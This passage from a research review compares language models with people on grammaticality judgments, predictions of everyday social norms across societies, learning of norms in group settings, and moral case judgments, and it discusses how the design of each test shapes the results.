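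Dentella and colleagues worry that this kind of defense makes it impossible to show that a model lacks an ability, because the model's supporters can always call a failed test unsuitable. That would be a serious problem if every failure could be excused this way, but models can fail the probability test too, as davinci2 and davinci3 did with nested clauses.

### Whether newer models still favor "yes"

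The models in this dispute are now several generations old. In *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024), Dentella and colleagues repeated the test on four of the constructions with Google's Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. ChatGPT-4 did best, but the models were still right more often about grammatical sentences than ungrammatical ones.

Studies of other subjects suggest that the problem persists in a different form. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models strongly favor "yes" on logic questions and others "no". *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports similar biases across ten leading models. It explains that these are hard to diagnose because a model that answers "yes" may agree with the statement, favor the word "yes" or favor whichever option comes first. Reversing the question can change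 all three at once, so a researcher has to vary them separately, for instance by asking the model to choose between A and B and switching which letter means "grammatical".

### Agreement with linguists and the public

Forced choice avoids the words "yes" and "no". In *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) gave ChatGPT the sentences that Sprouse and colleagues had taken from *Linguistic Inquiry*, using the same three tasks. They ran each item 50 times, each time in a new conversation, and told ChatGPT to act as a linguist.

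| Task | Correlation between ChatGPT and the public |
|---|---:|
| Magnitude estimation | 0.69 |
| 7-point scale | 0.72 |
| Forced choice | 0.39 |

Forced choice has the lowest correlation, yet ChatGPT chose the sentence that linguists preferred 88% of the time, almost as often as people did (89%). This February 2023 version of ChatGPT could clearly do better than the 57% that Dentella and colleagues got with yes-or-no questions that same month. But the two studies used different sentences, and the earlier one included some unusually hard constructions, so the task alone may not explain the gap.

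The correlation is low partly because forced-choice percentages mean different things for people and for a model. If 70% of people prefer one sentence, ChatGPT might choose it all 50 times, because 50 runs of one model are more like one person answering 50 times than like 50 people. If it did this for every pair, it would always agree with the majority but wouldn't reflect how divided people are.

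ChatGPT agreed with linguists on 73% to 95% of the 148 contrasts, depending on the task and the statistical test. On the strictest test of the magnitude estimation ratings, ChatGPT agreed with linguists on 108 contrasts and the public agreed with them on 127. In seven contrasts, ChatGPT clearly preferred the sentence that linguists considered worse, while the public did so in two.

In *Evaluating Grammatical Well-Formedness in Large Language Models* (2024), the same researchers used the machine-translated sentences that Lau and colleagues had tested. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with people's at 0.81 to 0.84, whether it chose from two options, chose from four or gave a number up to 100. One person's ratings had correlated with everyone else's average at about 0.67, but ChatGPT's ratings were averaged over 50 runs, which gives it an advantage in this comparison. Vicuna, a smaller open model,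 reached only 0.49 on the four-option scale and rated most sentences "somewhat natural", however bad the translation was.

Liu and Reiter (2026), in *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, repeated the forced-choice test on five models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used the original 150 contrasts, minus two duplicates. Most models chose the linguists' preferred sentence more often than people did. Across 11 types of contrast, the models' scores correlated with people's at 0.63 to 0.92, depending on the model and the wording of the instructions.

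The public did worst on ellipsis, where a speaker leaves out words, as in "Ann can swim and Bob can too". People agreed with the linguists' choice of sentence about 80% of the time there. The models did worst on binding, the rules that govern which words "himself" or "her" can refer to. By Liu and Reiter's measure, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were the most like people's and Claude's were the least. Claude agreed with the linguists almost perfectly, even on the constructions people found hard, which made it a worse model of an ordinary speaker.

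The *Linguistic Inquiry* sentences had been in print for years, often with an asterisk marking the bad ones, so a model may have seen the answers during training. Jang, Ilinykh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Sentence Acceptability Judgments in Multimodal Contexts*, avoided this by using text that appeared online after the models' training had ended. They ran some of it through machine translation to create flawed sentences. According to Lappin, the ratings that models gave when asked had these correlations with people's:

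| Model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.89 |
| InternVL3, larger version | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5, larger version | 0.84 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.39 |

The high scores on new sentences make it unlikely that the models had only memorized the answers. LLaVA's low score fits Hu and Levy's warning, since LLaVA did about as well as the other open models when the researchers used sentence probabilities, corrected for length, instead of asking the model. Lappin suggests that it did badly when asked because its developers hadn't trained it to follow instructions.

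For InternVL3, asking worked better than using probabilities (0.88 against 0.72). Hu and Levy mostly compared closely matched sentences, whereas Jang and colleagues compared sentences about different things, so the two results don't contradict each other. If a model interprets the question correctly, its answer needn't depend on a sentence's subject matter, whereas probabilities still do after they are corrected for length. Asking may therefore be the better method for a recent model and a varied set of sentences.

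### What the model has just read or seen

Researchers usually test sentences one at a time, but people use chatbots in long conversations. In *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022) put up to about 1,000 tokens (words and word fragments) of other text before each minimal pair, then checked which sentence was more probable. They tested GPT-2 and five sizes of OPT.

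Putting unrelated Wikipedia passages before the test pair made almost no difference to accuracy. Grammatical sentences with the same construction as the pair raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Ungrammatical sentences that all broke the same rule as the bad sentence in the pair lowered the largest model's accuracy by more than 70 points, to far below chance. When the earlier sentences broke other rules, accuracy fell by at most 20 points.

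The models were probably continuing the pattern. After dozens of sentences like "the keys is on the table", another with the same mistake is a sensible prediction. The largest model had learned the rule, since it got most pairs right without the bad examples, and it had to detect the mistake in some form to continue it. A person reading an essay full of agreement errors would also expect more of them, but would still call them errors.

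It is unclear whether newer models still show this effect. It was strongest in the largest of the models, and newer ones are generally better at picking up patterns from what they have just read, so their probabilities might shift even more. But training to answer questions could help a chatbot distinguish what is likely in a document from what is correct English. *Assessing the Effect of Context in Multi-domain Acceptability Judgment* (2026) found that telling models what kind of text a sentence came from could change their ratings, by amounts that varied between models, but it didn't surround the sentences with bad grammar. A direct test would put the same ungrammatical passages before each pair, then measure both the model's probabilities and its answer when asked about grammaticality.

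Jang and colleagues showed people and models an image before each sentence they rated, sometimes relevant and sometimes not. The images barely changed people's ratings but moved models' ratings toward the middle of the scale, much as reading other text does to people's ratings. According to Lappin, they suggest that people can easily ignore a picture when they judge a sentence, while a model processes the image and the sentence together.

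Two related studies fit this explanation. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) found that images made models less accurate at rating single words, for instance on how concrete they were. Images did not cause this problem for people in a matching experiment. Models seem to respond to written context more like people do. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026), added text moved two models' ratings of how much sense a sentence made toward the middle of the scale, and the effect on one model was almost identical to the effect on people.

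### A language with little text

Most of these results are for English, which has more training text than any other language. Arabov and Khaybullina (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, studied Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. They assembled 46.9 million tokens of Bashkir web text, about half the amount of English text that Lau and colleagues used for their small models in 2016.

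Arabov and Khaybullina had models write in Bashkir, then compared native speakers' scores for the texts with scores from other models acting as judges. The correlations were 0.33 to 0.46 for grammar and coherence. The correlation for "language correctness", which was scored separately, was only 0.16 and could easily be due to chance. They conclude that native speakers are still necessary.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.89 for GPT-4o. Scoring a passage is harder than rating a sentence, and any disagreement among the native speakers would lower the correlation with any judge. But the study shows that a researcher can't assume a model will judge Bashkir well because it judges English well. The same caution applies to judging the manners of a community that few people have written about.

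### Matching ratings and matching knowledge

When a model's ratings match people's on new sentences, it must have information that lets it rank those sentences roughly as people do. Its ratings can then be used to predict how a sentence will sound to most English speakers, but they don't show that the model and the speakers know the same rules, because a rating also depends on memory, attention and how the judge understands the question.

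For example, the earlier sentence about the letter and the clerk can sound better to people when the verb "lost" is missing. A model can look back at every word, so it may detect that "clerk" has no verb and rate the sentence differently than people do, even if both have learned the same rule. Lappin cites Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen's argument that this near-perfect access to earlier words helps explain why current models beat people at most linguistic tasks.

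Matching ratings can also hide differences. Suppose a model has learned only that a plural noun near the start of a sentence usually goes with a plural verb. Its ratings would match people's on "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and thousands of similar sentences. But it would wrongly prefer "are" in "The cabinet with the keys is open" if it treated "keys" as the noun that determines the verb. To test whether the model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, a researcher needs sentences where that rule and the shortcut predict different verbs. More ordinary sentences would raise confidence in the correlation but wouldn't show which of the two the model had learned.

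## Comparing models with people on everyday social norms

In May 2025, Strimling and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predict how appropriate Americans would find 555 combinations of behavior and situation, such as reading in church or flirting at a job interview. The model's predictions were closer to the survey's averages than the ratings of any of the 555 people who took the survey. This doesn't show that GPT-4.5 predicts American norms better than Americans can, because the people gave their own ratings instead of predicting other people's. Members of the same team later got much weaker results when they tested models on other societies.

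### Predicting American ratings

Strimling and colleagues told GPT-4.5 to imagine that people from the United States had rated a combination from 0 to 9, and to estimate the average rating to two decimal places. They specified that "writing on a bus" meant writing while riding the bus, not on its surface. They asked about each combination five times and averaged the answers. In August 2025, they repeated the test with three newer models.

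For each model and each person, they then calculated the average distance from the survey's averages:

| Model | Average error (points) | People it beat | People it beat with rounded predictions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

Participants could give only whole-number ratings, whereas a model could answer 6.43. The last column shows the results with the models' predictions rounded, which removes this advantage. Each person had rated only 50 combinations, but comparing people and models on the same 50 made little difference to the results.

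GPT-5's predictions explained 91% of the variance in the averages, compared with 89% for GPT-4.5 and 82% for Claude. Variance explained is the square of the correlation, so GPT-5's correlation with the averages was about 0.95. However, GPT-5 had a larger average error than GPT-4.5. This can happen because a model that rated everything one point too high would correlate perfectly with the averages and still be wrong every time.

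### Why a good guess at the average beats most people

The participants gave their own ratings, while the models predicted the average. A participant with an unusual opinion therefore counted as inaccurate, even if she knew that her opinion was unusual. In this invented example, four people rate three combinations:

| | Nina | Omar | Leo | Rosa | Group average | Model's prediction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
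| Humming on a bus | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Eating in class | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Napping in the park | 5 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Average distance from the group average | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.33 | | 1.00 |

The model is off by one point every time, but it beats all four people. Omar might know that he minds humming less than most people do. If the researcher had asked him to predict the average, he might have answered 4, 4 and 7. He would have been off by only 0.33 points on average and beaten the model.

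Individual ratings in the real survey varied enough that this effect could be large. The typical standard error was 0.32 with about 40 ratings per combination, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2 points. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, the typical person was about 1.6 points from the average. All four models had average errors of about half that.

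A fairer test would compare one average with another. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* did this for forecasts of real events and found no clear difference in accuracy between the combined predictions of 12 models and those of 925 people. For the norms survey, this would mean comparing the average ratings of a second group of Americans with those of the first. With 40 new ratings per combination, the two sets of averages should differ by about 0.36 points. GPT-4.5's error was nearly twice as large, so a second group of 40 Americans would probably have been more accurate.

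Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed but argue that people's ratings are mostly estimates of a shared standard, so people and models were estimating the same thing. They cite research on pluralistic ignorance, which shows that people routinely try to work out what others think.

This defense can be tested by asking participants to predict the average rating. If they were already estimating a shared standard, their accuracy should barely improve. A large improvement would mean that their original ratings also contained personal opinions. Krupka and Weber's matching game, which pays people to give the most common answer, could be used for this test. Strimling and colleagues suggest giving people and models the same prediction task in future research.

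In the blog post *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that the contest was rigged in people's favor, because people's answers defined what was correct. That is true, but scoring people's opinions as predictions favored the models. He also warns against confusing knowledge of norms with an inclination to follow them. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with imperial China's examinations, in which candidates for office wrote essays on Confucian ethics. A good essay showed that the candidate knew what the examiners wanted to hear, but not that he would govern ethically.

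The results also reveal little about how the models learned the norms. Strimling and colleagues conclude that statistical learning from language is enough to predict a society's norms this well, but all four models had also been through post-training, which may have contributed. Testing models before post-training would show more clearly what they had learned from predicting text.

### What the models got wrong

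Most of the models' largest errors involved behaviors that are either more or less acceptable in a particular place than usual. The table shows five of GPT-4.5's ten worst predictions, with the other models' errors on the same combinations of behavior and place. A minus sign means the model's prediction was too low.

| | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
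| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that people thought of hymns and prayers when they rated reading in church, while the models rated it as if the person were absorbed in a book. Mumbling usually sounds bad, but it is the most considerate way to talk at the movies. The models may have rated kissing at the movies too favorably because films and novels show it so often and seldom mention the people in the next row. The researchers say these explanations are guesses. It is harder to explain why GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room as rude. It may have rated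 the scene as if nobody else were there.

Only GPT-4.5 made a large error about waving, but the four models tended to be wrong in the same direction, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. Averaging their predictions would therefore cancel out only some of the errors. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) describes a similar problem with responses to news headlines, where simply averaging several models could make bias worse because the models were too alike.

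### Ninety societies

A person who has lived only in Ohio might predict American ratings well but know nothing about manners in Ghana. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies to test whether models know how norms differ between societies. Participants rated 150 scenarios (15 behaviors in each of 10 situations) on a six-point scale from −2.5 to +2.5.

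The researchers asked four models to predict each society's average for each scenario. After exploring the results for GPT-5, they publicly registered two hypotheses and then tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One hypothesis was that models would underestimate the differences between societies, and the other concerned which behaviors they would predict most accurately. Both hypotheses held in all three models.

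| Model | Size of differences between societies, compared with the survey | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society | Average share of people beaten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58% |

The first column of figures compares how much the predictions and the survey averages varied across societies for the same scenario. Some of the variation in the survey is due to chance, because a typical average came from only 54 ratings. After correcting for this, Eriksson and colleagues still found that the models predicted only about half the real variation.

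The correlation across societies measures how well a model identifies which societies are more accepting of a behavior. Chance differences in the survey would limit even a perfect model to about 0.90, but the four models averaged between 0.23 and 0.33. The correlation was below 0.30 for roughly half to two-thirds of the scenarios, depending on the model.

The last column can be compared with the main result of the American study, in which GPT-5 beat 99% of Americans. Across the 90 societies, it beat an average of only 55% of respondents, with a range from 5% in one society to 94% in another. The two surveys used different behaviors and rating scales, so the change of societies doesn't explain the whole drop. Still, the drop shows that a model can beat nearly everyone in one survey and do much worse in another, even though both comparisons give models the same advantage over individuals.

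About 70% of the respondents were students, and the samples didn't represent whole populations. To check whether this explained the weak results, Eriksson and colleagues told GPT-5 to predict the ratings of university students. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.30 with the students' average ratings, hardly better than the 0.28 it got when asked about people in general.

### Knowing what societies share but not how they differ

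A society's rating of a scenario has two parts:

society's rating = average across all societies + that society's difference from the average

Arguing in a library might get a low rating almost everywhere, and laughing at a party a high one. A model that knows only these averages can do very well within each society and still know nothing about how societies differ. The invented figures below show an even more extreme case:

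| | Society A, survey | Society A, model | Society B, survey | Society B, model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Laughing at a party | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Eating on a bus | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Arguing in a library | −1.8 | −2.1 | −2.2 | −1.9 |

Within each society, the model's predictions correlate with the survey at above 0.99. But it wrongly predicts that society B is more permissive in all three scenarios, and the differences it predicts between the societies are only half as large as the real ones. A traveler who relied on it would know that arguing in a library is worse than eating on a bus, but would be wrong about which society objects more to eating on a bus.

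The same thing can happen with dialects. Many people around Pittsburgh and in Scotland accept "The car needs washed", which sounds wrong to most other English speakers. A Londoner asked to predict how people in Pittsburgh would rate 150 ordinary English sentences would probably do very well, because Londoners and Pittsburghers would rate nearly all of them the same way. She could do this without knowing how Pittsburghers feel about "The car needs washed". To test her knowledge of the dialect, a linguist would have to use sentences that the two groups rate differently.

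The models predicted differences between societies more accurately for some behaviors than for others. For GPT-5, the average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing on the mouth and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The survey also asked what people might find wrong with each scenario. All four models did better on behaviors that respondents often described as vulgar, as Eriksson and colleagues had predicted.

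They suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences when vulgarity is involved. Travel writers may warn couples against kissing in public, but they have little reason to explain how much people in a country mind talking on a bus. This fits the idea that models learn norms from text, which implies that they learn less about norms people follow without discussing. The explanation remains tentative, though, because the survey covered only 15 behaviors.

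#### Asking in the local language

The main prompts were in English, although the respondents had answered in their own languages. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated part of the test in local languages for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. Correlations across societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the predicted differences became larger.

Larger predicted differences weren't necessarily more accurate. When asked in local languages, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted differences 82% as large as those in the survey, up from 41% in English, but its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were especially useful to compare because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models predicted how the two countries' ratings differed, whether asked in English or Arabic.

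#### The default society

Eriksson and colleagues also had the models rate the scenarios without naming a society. For three of the four models, these ratings were closest to the model's own predictions for the United States. Claude's were closest to its predictions for Australia, with the United States second.

The models' default answers weren't especially close to what Americans had said. Of the 90 surveyed societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest, depending on the model. A model's default answers were therefore closer to its portrayal of Americans than to Americans' own answers. Someone in Nairobi who asks a chatbot whether it is rude to eat on the bus, without saying where she is, may get an answer that suits neither Kenya nor the United States.

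#### Changes over time

Norms also change within a society, and the models had trouble predicting those changes too. An earlier survey, from the start of the century, covered 26 of the same societies and 120 of the scenarios. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate ratings for the present and for 20 years earlier, then compared the predicted changes with the difference between the two surveys. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude got the direction of change right for 46% to 52% of the scenarios, while always guessing that people had become more permissive would have been right for 56%. Gemini did better, at 65%. GPT-5 and Claude predicted the size of the changes with some success, but not when the researchers left out the scenarios about listening to music on headphones.

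### Knowing the rule and knowing the country

Some tests make it easier to tell whether a model lacks a norm or has trouble applying it. NormAd, which Rao and colleagues introduced in 2025, contains 2,615 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The model must classify someone's behavior in each story as acceptable, unacceptable or neither. In one version the prompt includes the relevant rule, and in another it includes only the name of a country.

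Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, gave the test to several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Luna's accuracy fell from 90% when given the rule to 56% when given only the country, and Gemini's fell from 93% to 65%. This looks like strong evidence that models can apply norms but don't know which norms belong to which country.

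But Singh and colleagues found a flaw in the test. In about 30% of the stories, the correct answer is "neither" because the test's designers paired the story with a rule from another culture that doesn't apply to it. When the model sees only a country, it never sees that rule and can't know that it is irrelevant. Singh and colleagues therefore also asked for a simple yes or no on the remaining stories. Averaging each model's accuracy on acceptable and unacceptable behavior gives these results:

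| Model | Given the rule | Given only the country |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 94% |

Gemini reasoned before answering and Luna did not, which may account for some of the gap between them. Gemini's 94% doesn't contradict the weak correlations in the 90-society study, because the tasks were different. In NormAd, a model judges whether someone has broken a definite rule of etiquette. It can pass by knowing such rules or by recognizing behavior that would be rude almost anywhere. It doesn't have to predict whether people in Poland mind talking on a bus slightly more than people in Peru do.

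The way a question is asked can reverse the kind of mistake a model seems to make. In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 3,323 norms that they had labeled as either universal, such as the ban on torture, or specific to a culture. When the models had to choose between these labels, they were more likely to call a universal norm cultural than the reverse. GPT-4.1 called 70% of the universal norms cultural. When the researchers instead asked about one country at a time, the models rarely linked a universal norm to a country, but they often linked a cultural norm to the wrong country. Llama 4 Maverick did so for 33% of the cultural norms.

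Some of these errors may be correct answers. Liang and colleagues use the rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice as an example of Chinese etiquette, but people in Japan observe it too. A model that links the rule to Japan is therefore correct, even though the label omits Japan.

### How people expect others to react

A newcomer needs to know what will happen if someone breaks a norm, as well as what the norm is. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, asked 871 Americans about 450 everyday violations, such as a man wearing his brother's underwear. Cristina Bicchieri, whose account of social norms depends on what people expect of one another, was one of the researchers. Participants said how other people would react and how they should react. Their answers depended heavily on how well the observer knew the offender:

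| Observer | Would do nothing | Would confront the offender |
|---|---:|---:|
| Family or close friend | 22% | 35% |
| Coworker or acquaintance | 38% | 12.5% |
| Stranger | 60% | 8% |

Rai and colleagues explain that strangers often lack the standing to intervene, so it can be rude for them to correct someone else's rudeness. People also expected a fair amount of gossip, even though they didn't think others should gossip.

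The researchers put the same questions to six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models expected more gossip and more verbal confrontation than people did. When asked what observers should do, the models chose gossip less and confrontation more, while people still preferred restraint. The larger commercial models expected inaction more often from strangers than from friends, but agreement between models and people was lowest for strangers.

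Models also underpredicted some of the gentler reactions. Shame and guilt made up about 19% of the reactions people expected from the offender's family and close friends, compared with 4% to 11% in the models' answers. Someone ashamed of a brother's behavior may apologize for him or speak to him privately, and a model that predicts only anger and contempt would miss this.

These comparisons are less precise than those in the American norms study, because some violations may have had only three human raters. The participants also said how they expected observers to react, not how observers actually reacted, and people tend to overestimate how harshly others will react. If these participants overestimated too, the models were even further from real behavior than from the participants' answers.

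Rai and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the models' harshness. People write more about outrage than about letting something go, and developers may reward models for giving clear moral verdicts or condemning bad behavior. The first reason concerns pretraining and the others post-training, but the researchers tested only models that had been through both. Whatever the cause, a person who asks a chatbot how her coworkers will react to a mistake may expect more hostility than she will face.

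### Learning a norm from other people's reactions

Every test so far measures what a model already knows. People joining a new group also have to pick up its norms from how others behave and what they object to. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tests whether models can do this by putting them into group chats whose other members, also played by a model, follow a hidden norm. In one chat, students might respond to bad exam results with dark jokes and find sympathy awkward. If the model being tested offered sympathy, the others would show disapproval.

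After such a reaction, Claude Opus 4.7 apologized or changed its behavior 84% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 80%, and four open models 58% to 72%. Models responded better to direct criticism (80%) than to mockery (61%). Seeing more examples of the norm before the first mistake was associated with fewer later mistakes for Claude and Gemini, but not for the open models.

The models' defaults sometimes overrode the local norm. The models followed the norm 99% of the time in chats where people used informal address, but only 64% of the time where people used formal address. Jacniacki and Bilski detected this because they tested norms in opposite pairs. If they had tested only informal groups, a model that always used informal address would have seemed very good at learning norms.

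A model might still recognize dark humor or formal address from its training text. To rule this out, *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 invented, arbitrary norms, such as lining up in a zigzag or leaving a café only by certain doors. A newcomer moves around a simple simulated place, trying to complete a task while other characters do the same. It can break the norm, but anyone who does gets a red X that everyone can see. After 200 steps, the researchers test whether the newcomer can complete new tasks without breaking the norm.

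| | Completed the task without breaking the norm |
|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 91% |
| Best human attempt at each norm | 88% |

Once GPT-5.6 Sol had the right norm, it could usually follow it, so its main difficulty was working out what the norm was. The human figure counts only the best attempt at each of 25 norms, so it shows that people can solve the task, but not how well a typical person does.

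The models learned most from their own red Xs, less from other characters' red Xs, and almost nothing from watching others behave correctly. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that nobody could go near a member of another group. It then saw other characters do so 173 times without getting a red X, but revised this rule only after its own move got one.

By the size principle, so many unpunished cases were strong evidence that the move was allowed. People seem to use such evidence more. Most participants in Li and colleagues' study said they relied on watching others at least as much as on their own mistakes.

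Li and colleagues also trained a small model on some of the norms and tested it on others of the same kind. Its success rate rose from 0% to 14%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching the other characters.

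## Comparing models with people on moral cases

In 2021, researchers in Seattle released Delphi, a language model trained to predict whether Americans would call an act right or wrong. It agreed with people more than 90% of the time on judgments like those it had learned from. But on exceptions to rules, it did about as well as a program that always answers "no". Much of the later work therefore studies what changes a model's answers as well as how often they match people's.

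### Delphi and exceptions to rules

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgments, mostly from educated white crowd workers in the United States. They took the approach from Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to collect many people's judgments about many cases and look for the patterns behind them.

Delphi matched the crowd workers on 92.8% of the judgments it hadn't seen, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, which hadn't been trained on such judgments. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The researchers also wrote 259 situations by adding details to simple acts. When a detail made people's judgments harsher or milder, Delphi's predictions always moved in the same direction as people's judgments.

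Delphi could still fail on unusual questions, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. It also called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as the answer key instead of the crowd. They combined 38 rights with 213 groups of people to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", it rejected only 0.2%. The original wording can be read as a description of the world as it is, which may explain some of the apparent prejudice.

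*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models can predict when people would allow someone to break a rule. It used 148 short cases about cutting in line, damaging a neighbor's property, and breaking an invented summer-camp rule against cannonballing into the pool. The cases varied in who would gain, who would lose, and whether the act would defeat the rule's purpose. For example, 88% of people would let a diabetic customer who urgently needed sugar order without waiting, but only 5% would let a traveler skip the line for a flight leaving in three hours.

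Jin and colleagues compared Delphi with several other models, including InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions:

| | Matched most people's answer | Mistakes that were too strict |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always answering "no" | 61% | 100% |
| Delphi | 61% | 98% |
| InstructGPT | 64% | 99% |
| InstructGPT, with guiding questions | 66% | 67% |

Delphi's score of 92.8% came from cases in the same collection as its training examples. The cases about exceptions to rules were less familiar, and Delphi nearly always applied the rule. InstructGPT behaved similarly. When the researchers asked it to explain its answers, 79% of its explanations quoted the rule without mentioning what was special about the case. In one case, it said cannonballing was not allowed because it would disturb an art class, although there was no art class that day.

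Before giving a verdict, InstructGPT answered the guiding questions about the purpose of the rule and what people would gain or lose. The questions raised its accuracy by less than two percentage points but made its mistakes less one-sided. It answered the question about the rule's purpose correctly only 40% of the time, compared with 37% for guessing.

### Changing one thing at a time

Jin and colleagues' cases work somewhat like minimal pairs in grammar. For example, two customers want to skip the same line at the same deli, and only their reasons differ. If a model judges the two cases differently, it is probably because of those reasons.

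Overall agreement can't show this. In the invented example below, people and two models judge ten stories in which someone causes harm to prevent a greater harm. The harm is a side effect in five stories and the means of preventing the greater harm in the other five.

| | Allow harm as a side effect | Allow harm as a means | Difference | Agreement with people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 40 points | |
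| Model A | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 points | 8 of 10 |
| Model B | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80 points | 8 of 10 |

Both models agree with people on eight stories, but Model A gives no weight to the distinction between means and side effects, while Model B gives it twice the weight that people do.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, made this kind of comparison with 62 moral stories from psychology experiments. In one, a teenager is about to set off explosives by accident, which would bring a building down on a crowd. You can prevent this only by dropping a cinderblock on his head, which will kill him. Most people (72%) said this was permissible. The researchers labeled each story by features such as whether the harm was a means or a side effect, then calculated

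effect of a feature = share of "yes" answers with the feature − share of "yes" answers without it

People generally find harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means, but no model clearly showed this preference. Among the models, only ChatGPT and GPT-4 resembled people in being less willing to permit harm involving personal force, such as pushing someone. People were more lenient when the person acting would save their own life as well as others'. ChatGPT and GPT-4 leaned the other way, which Nie and colleagues say might be desirable in a machine.

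The missing preference for side effects fits the strong nativist prediction that a learner without built-in moral principles would have trouble with cases like Ned's and Oscar's. But the evidence is weak because the models were early and there were few stories. The stories also differed in more than one feature, so comparing averages controls for other differences less well than a true minimal pair does. In addition, philosophers have explained the distinction at length, and the models' training data probably included some of their work.

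*MoCa* also shows that overall agreement can be misleading. GPT-4 had the highest score, agreeing with people on 42% of the stories when the possible answers were "yes", "no" and "ambiguous". People were divided on 29 of the 62 stories, so a model that answered "ambiguous" every time would have scored 47%.

The researchers also searched for a prompt that would make an earlier model agree with people more. The best one they found, "James is a consequentialist" (someone who judges acts by their results), raised agreement from 32% to 40%. But it made the model worse at distinguishing acts that people clearly allowed from acts they clearly rejected. Given one of each, the model originally rated the allowed act as more permissible 67% of the time. With the new prompt, it did so 46% of the time, no better than guessing.

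### When the order of the options decides the answer

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even the labels on the options could change a model's verdict. They repeated a 2024 study by Kazuhiro Takemoto based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. The model must choose which of two groups of people the car kills, and the options are labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2".

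Takemoto had concluded that models shared some human preferences, such as saving more lives. When Oh and Demberg relabeled the cases "(A)" and "(B)", one of the models, Llama 2 7B, almost always chose "(B)" or gave no usable answer, and nearly all its apparent moral preferences reversed.

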